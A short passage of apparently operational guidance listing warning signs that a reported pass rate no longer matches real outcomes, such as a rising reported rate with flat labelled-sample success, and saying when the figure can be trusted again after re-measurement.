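- The reported rate rises clearly while the success rate in the labelled samples stays flat or falls.
- Complaints or reopened tickets become more common among passed runs while the reported rate holds steady or rises.

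The team can use the figure again once it has fixed the cause and measured the error rates on a new random sample of final outputs.
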